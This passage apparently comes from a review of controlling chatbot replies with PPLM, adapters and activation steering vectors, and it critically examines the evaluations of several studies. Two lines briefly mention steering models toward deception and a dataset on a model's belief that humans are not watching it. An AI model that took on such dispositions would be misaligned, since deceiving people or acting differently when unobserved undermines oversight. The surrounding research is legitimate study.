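The dialogue histories came from 100 conversations between people. A moving window split these into 1,100 histories of just two messages each. Of these, 80% were used to train the adapters and the rest to test them. The six attributes were positive sentiment, negative sentiment, questions, business, sport, and science and technology. Every system, including unsteered DialoGPT, generated ten replies and kept the one that the attribute model rated best, which makes unsteered DialoGPT a fair baseline.

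A separately trained classifier then judged whether each reply had the attribute. The average score was 49.5% for PPLM and 70.0% for the adapters. Averaging the appendix's figures for the individual attributes gives higher numbers, about 63% and 83%, but the order is the same. (This classifier did not cover questions.)

| Attribute | Human replies | Unsteered | Weighted decoding | PPLM | Adapter |
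|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45% | 66% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Negative | 11% | 19% | 29% | 40% | 73% |
| Business | 3% | 17% | 19% | 47% | 69% |
| Sport | 6% | 28% | 37% | 59% | 83% |
| Science and technology | 91% | 91% | 91% | 93% | 99% |

We can learn little about steering from the science and technology scores. Madotto and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT scores highly on this topic because people on Reddit often discuss technology, but ordinary human replies that didn't come from Reddit also score high, at 91%. The classifier is the more likely cause, because it learned its topics from news articles and seems to label most small talk as science and technology.

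The adapters' gains over the unsteered model range from 8 to 55 percentage points. On the log-odds scale that Bigelow and colleagues use, the gains are much more alike, between 1.9 and 2.5 for all five attributes. This would be expected if each adapter gave roughly the same push and the starting point determined how many percentage points that push added. The similarity could be due to chance, since there are only five attributes with about 200 replies each, and the figure for science and technology depends on two replies. The comparison is also between attributes, not between conversation histories.

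PPLM seems to have steered replies less than it steered continuations of short prefixes, though the comparison is rough because Madotto and colleagues didn't run both experiments. On short prefixes, PPLM had added 32 percentage points for sentiment to what selection alone achieved (1.4 in log-odds). On DialoGPT, it added 9 points for positive sentiment (0.5 in log-odds) and 20 for negative (1.0), despite many more updates per token. The drop fits the idea that a dialogue history makes replies harder to steer, but the two experiments also used different models, and people judged the text in one while a classifier judged it in the other.

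Crowdworkers made 4,200 judgements, each comparing replies from two systems after the same two messages. They could choose one reply, both or neither. The adapters beat PPLM when workers judged which reply had the attribute, and PPLM beat both weighted decoding and the unsteered model. No two systems differed significantly in how human their replies were judged to sound.

Although the crowdworkers could see the history, the absence of a difference in humanness is only weak evidence that steering preserved fit. They answered "both" in 56% to 78% of comparisons, and in 64% even when one reply came from a real person and the other from unsteered DialoGPT. A test that so rarely separates a small 2019 model from a person would probably miss a moderate loss of fit. In the study by See and colleagues, crowdworkers chatted for six turns and rated people 3.40 for humanness and the most engaging chatbot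 2.42. That study used a weaker model, but its crowdworkers also had much more of the conversation to judge from.

Madotto and colleagues measured fluency automatically with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less likely according to GPT-2. Lower values count as better. The unsteered model scored 39.6, the adapters 41.6 and PPLM 45.9. Human replies scored 49.3, worse than all three, so perplexity doesn't reliably show which replies are more fluent.

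### The claim about constrained histories

Madotto and colleagues read 200 of the adapters' replies to find out when DialoGPT is hard to steer, and concluded that the conversation history matters a great deal. They found replies "impressively natural and on-topic" after an open-ended history, but wrote that a reply "may sound sudden and out of context" after a more constrained one. Their evidence is this reading and a few examples in the appendix, without counts or ratings.

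In the open-ended example, two people discuss rainforests where visitors can zipline between trees. When steered towards questions, the adapter generates "But is it legal? Is there any trouble?" In the constrained example, one person asks if it is raining badly, and the other gives a garbled answer about walking to the food trucks. When steered towards science and technology, the adapter generates a reply that begins "i just use my laptop and play video games".

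The second reply is clearly worse, but the two examples differ in attribute as well as history. Almost any message can be answered with a question, while a remark about food trucks gives little opening to talk about computers. According to the appendix caption, the cause is a context that is "less natural" for the attribute. Such a mismatch between history and attribute is different from a history that leaves few suitable replies. The question "Which holiday was that?" leaves very few, yet it is in the same set as the rainforest example, and the adapter handled it tolerably by hedging about the one with candy and ending with "right?".

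Other examples in the appendix also fit the mismatch explanation better:

- After a plain greeting, about as open a history as there is, the adapter for business returned the greeting and then asked about a favourite brand of hair conditioner.
- Asked if it was raining, the adapter for sport replied that "the track is dry" but the racing still rough, which more or less answers the question.
- When someone said that friends were coming to visit and might go hiking, the adapter for negative sentiment called this a really good idea and then expressed sorrow that the person was "stuck in the slum of trash".

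The last reply at first fits the conversation so far, then abruptly turns negative because of the steering. According to the theory, this situation is dangerous because few sensible replies to such news are negative.

A handful of examples aren't enough to decide between the two explanations. A controlled comparison would keep the attribute and steering strength fixed and change only the history. Raters would score how well steered and unsteered replies fit the conversation, without knowing which were which. The unsteered replies are needed for comparison because some histories are hard for any model. For example, DialoGPT without steering replied to the message about food trucks with a wish for more variety in the weather.

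### Limited and overlapping vocabulary

Madotto and colleagues give two other reasons why steering is hard, both about word choice. The first is that the adapters rely on a small set of words. Negative replies are full of "horrible", "terrible" and "worst", and positive replies are full of "beautiful", "happy" and "wonderful". This is the best supported of their three explanations because they measured it. The ratio of distinct words to total words was 0.17 for the adapters, 0.22 for the unsteered model and 0.32 for people.

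The narrow vocabulary also explains some of the effect attributed to conversation history. "Horrible" suits a complaint about work but not a plan to go hiking, so a chatbot with few negative words will sound abrupt in many conversations. A chatbot that could express mild doubt about the weather on the trail might respond well to the same hiking plan. The vocabulary may be narrow partly because each adapter learned from PPLM's replies to fewer than 900 short histories.

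Their other explanation is that business vocabulary overlaps with other topics. It includes general words such as "car" and "store", while sport has "football" and "hockey", so a reply can use business words without sounding like business. This is plausible, but the data do little to support it. "Car" and "store" come from a list of words that occurred more than five times under one attribute and never under the other five, so they did not overlap in this sample. The business adapter scored lower than the sport adapter, 69% against 83%, but it also started lower, and the gains in log-odds were similar (2.3 and 2.5). Negative sentiment was harder to reach than positive, even though positive and negative words are about equally distinctive. In both comparisons, the starting point explains most of the gap.

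### Later work on dialogue control

Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) adapted PPLM to dialogue at about the same time, in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*. According to Madotto and colleagues, they compared three methods on 200 possible styles. Their best model used an extra token in the context to mark the style, and learned in training what the token meant. Learned control beat intervention at generation time both in this study and in the comparison of adapters with PPLM. The results of See and colleagues were mixed. They thought learned control safer, but crowdworkers found a version with weighted decoding more interesting than the baseline in 76% of comparisons, against 56% for conditional training at a similar level of specificity. Developers have since taken the learned approach much further. A system prompt works rather like a control code written in ordinary language,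 and training on instructions gives it its effect.

Smith and colleagues also remark that rewriting a text in a given style is more constrained than conversation. By that standard, writing a reply is more constrained than freely continuing a prefix but less constrained than translation, which Yang and Klein steered towards formality.

All of this work except the live chats in 2019 steered one reply at a time. In *Long-term Control for Dialogue Generation*, Ramakrishnan, Narangodage and colleagues (2022) instead set a goal for the rest of the conversation. To train customer service staff, they wanted a simulated customer that would use a given set of words at natural moments. The other speaker can take the conversation elsewhere, so the system has only indirect control. Older methods tended to cram all the words into the first reply, which satisfies a simple count of the words used but ruins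 the conversation.

The researchers proposed two kinds of measure. For the long-term success rate, a second language model plays the other speaker until the conversation ends:

$$s=\frac{n_w}{|W|}$$

*W* is the set of required words, and *n_w* is the number of them that appear in the system's replies. This measure allows each reply to affect later ones, but it ignores timing. For precision and recall, the system writes each reply after the real conversation up to that point, and a required word counts as correct only if the human reply at that point also contains it. Precision is the share of the system's required words that were correct, and recall is the share of the human speaker's required words that the system reproduced. These measures capture timing, but a bad reply never affects the next one because the history is always the real conversation.

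Their own method searches past conversations for similar moments, picks one where the required words came up later, and steers the model towards the reply that a person gave there. It produced 30% to 40% more of the required words than earlier methods, with fluency of at least 4.3 out of 5. It also generated several candidates for each reply and kept the one with the most required words. The earlier methods did not do this, so selection may account for part of the gain, as in the experiments on short prefixes.

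The most recent work in this line addresses the fixed steering strength. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, let the strength vary from token to token according to entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them:

$$p(w)\;\propto\;p_{\text{model}}(w)^{\alpha_m}\times p_{\text{attribute}}(w)^{\lambda\alpha_a},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{1}{1+e}$$

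Each *α* depends on the entropy *e* of its own distribution, either the chat model's or the attribute model's. The chat model's *α* approaches 2 when its entropy is low, which gives the chat model more weight, and falls towards 1 as its entropy rises, which gives the attribute more weight. The attribute's weight relative to the chat model's can therefore vary between half and twice *λ*, the overall strength that the operator sets. This range is wide enough to change the reply in the invented example of the mourning user and the user with a new job, where the cheerful reply took over at weights of 1.4 and 0.6.

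It is less clear whether entropy moves the weight in the right direction. Entropy is a reasonable measure of how constrained the next word is, and Shin and colleagues find it lowest for function words, whose positions grammar largely determines. But entropy may be high at the start of a condolence even when the model correctly gives "wonderful" a low probability. High entropy would then give the attribute more weight at the wrong moment. The tests may not have exposed this problem because the target seems to have been the emotion of the reply a person actually gave, which suits the conversation so far.

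Shin and colleagues tested the method on 1,286 replies in everyday conversations. With the small DialoGPT (176 million parameters), adding the method to Yang and Klein's raised the share of replies with the target emotion from 77.0% to 81.0%, and adding it to a newer one called Director raised the share from 79.9% to 82.8%. Grammar scores hardly changed. Larger models benefited much less. With Director, the method produced 37 more replies with the target emotion for DialoGPT, 5 more for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 3 more for Llama2-7B.

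## Single-reply tests on instruction-tuned models

Most recent research on activation steering uses instruction-tuned models, which are trained to carry out requests in ordinary language. A typical test gives the model one message, steers the reply, and starts afresh with the next message. Since the reply has to fit only that message and not an earlier conversation, these tests can show how much steering depends on the input alone.

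### Building a steering vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built their vectors from multiple-choice questions. One of their datasets concerns whether the model believes that humans are not watching it. Each question comes with one answer that shows the attribute and one that doesn't, labelled A and B in random order. The researchers ran the model on the question with each answer in turn and recorded the activations at the answer letter, in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

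$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D}\big[a(x,y_+)-a(x,y_-)\big]$$

*D* is the set of questions, *x* is a question, *y₊* and *y₋* are the answers with and without the attribute, and *a* stands for the activations. Subtraction removes what the two versions share, which is mostly the question itself. Averaging then cancels differences that vary from question to question. For example, if activations had only two numbers and two pairs differed by (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average difference would be (2, 0).

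Anything that consistently separates the two sets of examples stays in the vector, whether or not the researcher intended it. Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters because, if A had always marked the attribute, the vector could have represented the letter A.

### One vector, different effects

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer with the attribute:

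$$m(\lambda)=\text{logit}(y_+)-\text{logit}(y_-)$$

They did this at seven steering strengths *λ* from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and used its slope as their measure of steerability. A steep upward line means the vector works well on that question, and a downward line means it backfires.

The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one answer against the other. In the belief model, steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so every question in a dataset should have the same slope. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the attribute on almost half of the questions. Differences in starting probability cannot explain this variation, because the log-odds scale already accounts for them. The belief model's close fit was to averages over many contexts, which can hide large differences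 between individual questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was labelled A, others when it was labelled B, and many when it was "Yes" rather than "No", even though the training examples were balanced. The format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Ordinary conversation has no answer letters, so this problem may disappear in a chatbot, but other incidental features of a message could have a similar effect and would be harder to find.

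The researchers also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the attribute, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, and applied vectors built under different instructions. Datasets that were easy to steer under the usual prompt tended to stay easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, steering was somewhat weaker under the new instructions.

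To see what predicts this loss, they divided a borrowed vector's steerability by that of a vector built under the new instructions. This ratio tended to be lower when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two sets of instructions. The correlations were weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, but the pattern is a problem for operators, who steer a chatbot because it would otherwise behave differently. A dialogue history also changes the unsteered behaviour. If the pattern extends to conversations, a vector built from isolated questions should transfer worst where the history has changed the chatbot's usual answers most.

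### Predicting which vectors work

Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors built with seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effects of each varied widely across inputs, often including the opposite of the intended effect. No type was clearly best, and vectors meant to represent the same attribute often pointed in different directions.

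They found two properties of the training examples that predict success. The first is how well the individual differences averaged into the steering vector agree with each other. This is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If all the differences have the same length and an average pairwise similarity of *r*, then with many examples the typical difference has a similarity of about √*r* to the steering vector. When *r* is 0.81, that similarity is 0.9, so the vector represents most examples well. When *r* is 0.04, it is only 0.2, and the vector represents hardly any of them well.

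The other predictor of steering success is how well the activations with and without the attribute separate into two groups. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. Across 50 attributes, they found no relationship between steering success and the separation of the positive and negative examples (a correlation of −0.05). However, they measured separation as the distance between the two groups' averages, and groups with distant averages can still separate poorly if the examples in each are widely scattered. They also measured success by how strongly the steered replies showed the attribute, without subtracting how strongly the model showed it without steering. The two results may therefore be compatible, but neither gives an operator a rule that others have confirmed.

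It is also unclear how much reliability depends on the model. Tan and colleagues concluded that it depends mostly on the dataset, since datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too (a rank correlation of 0.77). But they compared only two models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences. Many models did not improve at all, and some got worse. The paper tested DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of early and late layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which carry a task from worked examples over to a new prompt. These methods are related to steering vectors but are not the same. The results don't refute the finding about datasets, but they are a good reason to retest a steering method whenever the operator changes the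 model.

### Personality traits and public figures

Multiple-choice tests measure a preference for one letter over another. Bas and Novak instead had Llama-3.1-8B write free-text replies, which GPT-4.1 scored as an LLM judge. They built each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. For comparison, they told the same model in the prompt what or whom to be. The judge scored how well replies showed the attribute, from 0 to 100:

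| Type of attribute | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply knowledge. This is plausible because an instruction that names Marie Curie puts her name in the context, where the model can attend to it when producing a fact about her, whereas a vector adds the same numbers whatever the next word is. The experiment doesn't settle this, because they steered only one layer and acknowledge that other layers might suit other attributes better.

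The scores in the table also don't measure whether the reply answered the question, so a steered reply could be convincingly extraverted and still ignore the user. The judge rated relevance separately, and it averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT model. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

The averages for relevance and coherence cover all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, so they may include settings that no operator would choose. But relevance and coherence fell across the whole range as the strength increased, while the attribute became more pronounced only up to a low or moderate setting and then weakened. In a test with a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

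### Prompting and steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that counts relevance in the main score. It asks Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary requests. There are 500 concepts. An LLM judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (*c*), for relevance to the request (*r*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

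$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. For example, a fluent essay about the bridge scores zero if the user asked for a soup recipe. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five requests, picked the best one, and measured its score on five other requests.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
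|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector learned by training | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. A feature's direction can serve as a steering vector. Both this method and the difference of means did about as badly on the larger model as on the smaller one, while prompting did much better on the larger one, presumably because that model follows instructions better.

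The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, scoring 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction that is useful for detecting an attribute can therefore still be ineffective for producing it.

The training data may have made these vectors less effective. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while the Gemma model to be steered wrote those that did not. The average difference between the two sets therefore probably reflects how the two models write as well as the concept. A trained vector is less affected in one respect, because training rewards useful changes to the output rather than just any difference between the sets.

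Prompting still leads on AxBench in late 2026, though other methods have narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled sparse autoencoder features more carefully and came close to the score of LoRA, another form of fine-tuning, which averaged 0.62 in the original results compared with 0.89 for prompting. Xenos and colleagues found prompting strongest on AxBench in October 2026, but their contrastive covariance steering beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. This agrees with the results for personality traits and public figures. It is easy to get a model to write about a topic by naming it in an instruction, while vectors do comparatively well on general dispositions.

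AxBench is also an incomplete guide for someone steering a chatbot's manner. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very specific, and that its requests are a general sample, not chosen to test particular concepts. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench checks for unwanted effects only on instruction following and fluency. The benchmark also uses one steering strength per concept for every request, so a good average can still include replies that were steered much too strongly or too weakly.

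### Why older results are hard to compare

These scores can't be compared directly with those of PPLM and its successors, which researchers tested on short prefixes. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran 12 systems on the same four sets of inputs and scored the attribute with the average of three classifiers, because the original papers had each used different inputs and a different single classifier.

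Eight of the new scores could be compared with scores in the original papers, and in five cases the new score was lower. PPLM's score rose slightly, from 79% to 82% on sentiment, and that of CAT-PAW, another weighted-decoding method, rose from 49% to 77% on topic. The score for DExperts, which raises the probability of words favoured by a model trained on the wanted kind of text, fell from 95% to 51%. The old and new scores correlated at only 0.31, so a ranking based on the original papers would have been of little use.

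Some of the new scores are doubtful as well. With two possible sentiments, 51% is about what a system would score if it ignored its target. Another system, Multi CTG, also matched chance almost exactly, scoring 50% on two sentiments, 25% on four topics and 12.5% on the eight combinations. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's code as a black box, and in these two cases the target may never have reached the model. The topic scores aren't strictly comparable either. PPLM and CAT-PAW had no settings for sport, business or world news, so their scores come only from science and technology, the easiest topic for every system.

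The comparison with prompting has further problems. The study's two instruction-tuned models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, date from 2023. The researchers conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform them, but their figures are mixed. On sentiment, Llama 2 with a plain instruction scored 91%, compared with 74% for PPLM and 93% for the best specialised system. On topic, it scored only 56%, compared with 84% for the best system. PPLM also ran on a version of GPT-2 that takes up about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, while Llama 2 takes up about 138, so a difference in their scores could come from the model as easily as from the steering method.

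How the two groups compare on fluency also depends on the measure. On sentiment, Falcon's texts had an average perplexity of about 3,100, against 30 for PPLM, which would make Falcon's writing look like gibberish. On a measure that corrects for rare words, their scores were similar, at 12.2 and 12.9. The study did not measure whether a text suits its input. A fair comparison would run PPLM and prompting on the same instruction-tuned model, with the same requests, and score relevance as AxBench does.

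### Returning to the question mid-reply

Steering can also fail in the middle of a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering the models towards an unrelated subject at every token. In one case, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards positions of the human body. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with a mostly sensible explanation. The steering stayed on throughout, and the new explanation still contained a stray reference to optics.

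An LLM judge split each reply into attempts wherever the model openly restarted, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers set the strength of each steering direction so that first attempts averaged about 30. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its replies and improved on its first attempt in about half of those, or 3.8% of all replies. For the four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the figure was below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Model size may explain the difference, but the 70-billion-parameter model also differs from the others in its training. The judge counted only open restarts, so these figures leave out replies that drifted back to the question without comment.

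To look for a cause inside the model, McKenzie and colleagues paired questions with either their own answers or answers to other questions. They found 26 sparse autoencoder features that responded differently to the two kinds of pairs. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity had no such effect. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happened without them. The features are also a mixed group, and the researchers avoid calling them a detector for off-topic text.

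The text already in the reply explains much of the behaviour. When researchers copied the start of an off-topic reply into an unsteered model, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. The comparable steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. A model can thus detect from the text alone that a reply has gone wrong, and steering makes it less likely to recover.

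Another experiment asked what keeps the reply on topic after a restart. All three conditions used the same steering, and a judge rated the relevance of the text that followed:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered reply | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text made the model considerably harder to steer away from the question. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the further gain after a restart either to the wording of the correction or to some process inside the model. Selection may also account for some of the gain. They define a successful episode as one in which the later attempt scored higher, so the third condition favours replies already known to have recovered.

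The resistance would matter to an operator mainly because the model cannot distinguish harmful steering from useful steering. Instructing Llama to stop and return to the topic if it went astray raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. A system prompt that tells a chatbot to stay on topic could therefore work against a vector the same operator added. However, the experiments steered towards random, unrelated subjects, and a vector for cheerfulness may not trigger the same resistance.

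### Side effects on discourse and style

A reply can answer the question, show the attribute and still be worse in ways that a fluency score misses. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared steered and unsteered replies from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. An LLM judge scored the replies on 15 properties, including formality, ambiguity and the use of evidence. Across 11 attributes, 424 of 495 comparisons showed a statistically significant change. With hundreds of questions per attribute, even small changes can be significant, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number.

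Steered replies were more ambiguous in 94% of the comparisons and more contradictory in 91%. Other properties, such as emotional tone, went up in some cases and down in others. Half of the steering strengths pushed towards the attribute and half away from it, which suggests that disturbing the activations makes replies more ambiguous and contradictory, whatever the attribute. Perplexity correlated at most 0.38 with any of the 15 properties, so a researcher who checked only perplexity would have missed most of the damage.

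Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo some of the changes by adding another vector, for example one for formality. This restored the original score in 78% of cases, and the model kept its preference for the steered answer in about 93%. The repair worked less well for repetition (48%). These figures are optimistic for practical use because the researchers tried several strengths on each reply, counted it as restored if any worked, and repaired only replies in which they already knew the property had changed from one extreme to the other.

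Instructions have side effects too. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 style words that researchers commonly put in chatbot prompts, such as "friendly", "expert" and "helpful". They asked eight models to adopt each style and had an LLM judge compare the replies with neutral ones of similar length. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly reply made the replies of six of the eight models less professional. The effects were not always mutual, since asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful.

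The team also compared ways of repairing an unwanted change while keeping the requested style:

| Repair | Change in requested style | Improvement in affected style | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming both styles in the prompt | −13.5 points | +28.5 points | 87.5% |
| Adding a steering vector | −21.9 points | +19.2 points | 50.0% |

The points are changes in how often the judge preferred a reply to the neutral one. A repair counted as successful if it brought the affected style to the intended side of 50%. Prompting did better on all three measures, although its averages include two models that could not be steered. Cho and colleagues attribute the conflict to word choice. Friendly replies contained more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", which also made them seem less professional. A vector for professionalism can only compensate by changing some of the words that made the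 reply friendly.

### From one reply to a conversation

Single-reply tests can help rule out unreliable vectors. If a vector backfires on almost half of isolated questions, an operator has little reason to expect dependable results from it in a conversation. The tests also give a rough range of strengths to try and a list of side effects to look for. Because each trial starts afresh, researchers can run thousands of them and know that a change came from the steering. Cho and colleagues recorded only first replies so that the dialogue history could not affect the results.

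Success in a single-reply test is harder to extend to a conversation. If steering spoiled 5% of replies independently, 64% of twenty-reply conversations would contain at least one spoiled reply. The actual share could differ, because a spoiled reply stays in the history and can affect later ones. The ambiguity and contradictions that Adarsh and colleagues found, for example, might build up over several turns or be cleared up in the next one.

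Tan and colleagues changed the instructions, and McKenzie and colleagues inserted on-topic text. These tests come closest to varying a dialogue history. Both changes affected how well steering worked, so earlier turns very probably do too. But an instruction states outright what the model should do, and the inserted text was part of the same reply rather than an earlier turn. In a real history, the user's messages contain facts, moods and requests that bear on the attribute only indirectly. None of these studies varied the earlier turns while keeping the last message, the vector and the strength the same.

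## Steering replies inside recorded human conversations

Recorded conversations supply the history that most single-reply tests leave out. A researcher stops a real dialogue at some point, gives the model everything said so far, and steers the next reply. The person's real reply is a rough guide to what would fit the conversation.

### Imitating individual tutors

In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) used chats between 21 human tutors and their students on an online maths platform. A typical chat has about 12 turns. The researchers wanted a model to answer each student as a particular tutor would, without an instruction describing that tutor's style.

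They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the tutors' messages, which produced a kind of average tutor. At each point where a tutor had written something, they had this model write a message too, and paired it with the real one. They then trained one steering vector *v*, shared by all tutors, and a strength *δ* for each tutor, by minimising this loss over the pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\delta v}(t)}{\pi(t)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\delta v}(\bar t)}{\pi(\bar t)}\right)$$

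Here *t* is the tutor's real message, *t̄* is the average tutor's message at the same point, *π* and *π_δv* are the model's probabilities without and with steering, and *σ* is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when steering makes the real message more likely relative to the average one. A vector with no effect gives a loss of 0.693. The trained vector had a modest effect, reaching 0.543 on validation dialogues, about the loss that a 1.4-fold increase in relative probability would give.

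The researchers compared the model's messages with the real ones in two ways. One was similarity in meaning, computed from numerical representations of the sentences. For the other, an LLM judge chose whether the steered or unsteered message was closer to the tutor's style:

| Part of the dialogue | Similarity, unsteered | Similarity, steered | Judge preferred steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% of turns | 0.392 | 0.321 | 57.1% |
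| Middle 80% | 0.385 | 0.426 | 58.7% |
| Last 10% | 0.330 | 0.349 | 56.4% |

Steering helped most in the middle of conversations, where tutors explain, give hints and correct mistakes. At the start, it made the messages less similar to the real ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to greetings, which vary little between tutors. The average tutor's greeting is already appropriate, so a vector that adds style to every message exaggerates the style there. They suggest using a lower steering strength for generic turns.

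Length may also play a part. The loss sums log-probabilities over all the words in a message, so long messages count for more, and the researchers noticed that full-strength steering made replies longer. A longer greeting will resemble a short one less. The figures for the three stages also average to the scores at the strongest setting in the study's comparison of strengths, which suggests they were measured at that setting. A weaker setting might have avoided the harm to greetings.

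It is less certain that the vector captured individual tutors. All the strengths are positive, and most are within about 20% of their average, so steering shifts every tutor's messages in the same direction, and most by similar amounts. Much of the gain could come from making a bland model sound more like human tutors in general. Swapping strengths between tutors would test this.

Two of the study's examples show how much depends on the student's last message. One student answered 1 when asked to fill the gap in "3 ÷ __ = 1". The unsteered model gave the solution away, while the steered model wrote "Nearly, not 1" and asked again, much as the real tutor had. Another student, working out (1 + 3 × 4) ÷ 2, forgot to add the 1 and proposed dividing 12 by 2. Steered towards a brisk tutor's style, the model replied "Yes" with a thumbs-up, which was suitably brief but confirmed a wrong answer. The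 study had no human raters and no comparison with prompting, so it gives no estimate of how often the steered model confirms wrong answers.

### Steering what a reply does

A tutor's style is a diffuse attribute. Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-IM*, steered something more definite, which is the kind of move a reply makes. They used three collections of recorded dialogues in which one person guides another through a task. In the largest, one person describes a route on a map, and the other, whose map differs slightly, has to draw it. The model takes the follower's part and can make five moves:

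- acknowledge what it heard
- check its understanding
- explain its own situation
- query, meaning ask for new information
- reply to a question

To build a direction for each move, the researchers recorded how the activations changed between the last token before a human reply and the first token of that reply. They then compared replies that made the move with replies that made other moves:

$$w\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}\left(\nu_{\text{move}}-\nu_{\text{other}}\right)$$

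The bracket is the ordinary difference between two averages. *Σ* describes how much the activations vary among replies of the same kind, and dividing by it gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons. These directions come from replies that follow real conversation history. This may matter because Bigelow and colleagues found that a persona's direction changed after a single earlier example.

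On the same held-out histories from the map dialogues, steering Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards a query raised the share of queries from 0.05 to 0.96, and steering towards an explanation raised the share of explanations from 0.07 to 0.70. Steering towards acknowledgements brought their share to 0.65, and steering towards checks brought theirs to 0.70. Only steering towards replies worked badly, with a share of 0.14, because the direction for replies overlaps with the one for acknowledgements.

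These figures are strong evidence that steering can change what a reply does when there is a real conversation history, but they don't show that the reply suits that history. In the map dialogues, people most often just acknowledged what they had heard, in 47% of turns. A model that asks a question 96% of the time, whatever came before, must be asking many unnecessary questions.

The researchers therefore also gave the model the move that the person had made at each point, and measured how often its reply made the same move. Steering raised this accuracy from 0.33 to 0.65. Accuracy was highest at moderate strengths, with 0.53 at a strength of 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.55 at 2. Directions from the map dialogues also worked in the other two collections without adjustment. Across three models and all three collections, accuracy averaged 60.0% with steering and 34.4% without. A prompting method that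 showed the model ten examples and picked the best of ten attempts reached 49.6%.

A deployed chatbot isn't given the right move, so Avsian and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the model's activations during the earlier turns. The network was right about 60% of the time. Using predicted moves instead of the right ones removed about half of the gain from steering. The whole system's accuracy was then 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.6% from fine-tuning on human replies.

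Part of that loss comes from the measure itself, because people also disagree about the right move. After the same question, "do you see what I mean", one follower said "yeah" and another asked whether to go straight up first. Where people's choices varied most, always guessing the most common move would match them only 49% of the time. The human move also isn't always the best one. One follower said "Uh-huh" when told to walk to the Roman baths, and said only a turn later that there were none on their map. A steered model that asked about the baths straight away would have been marked wrong.

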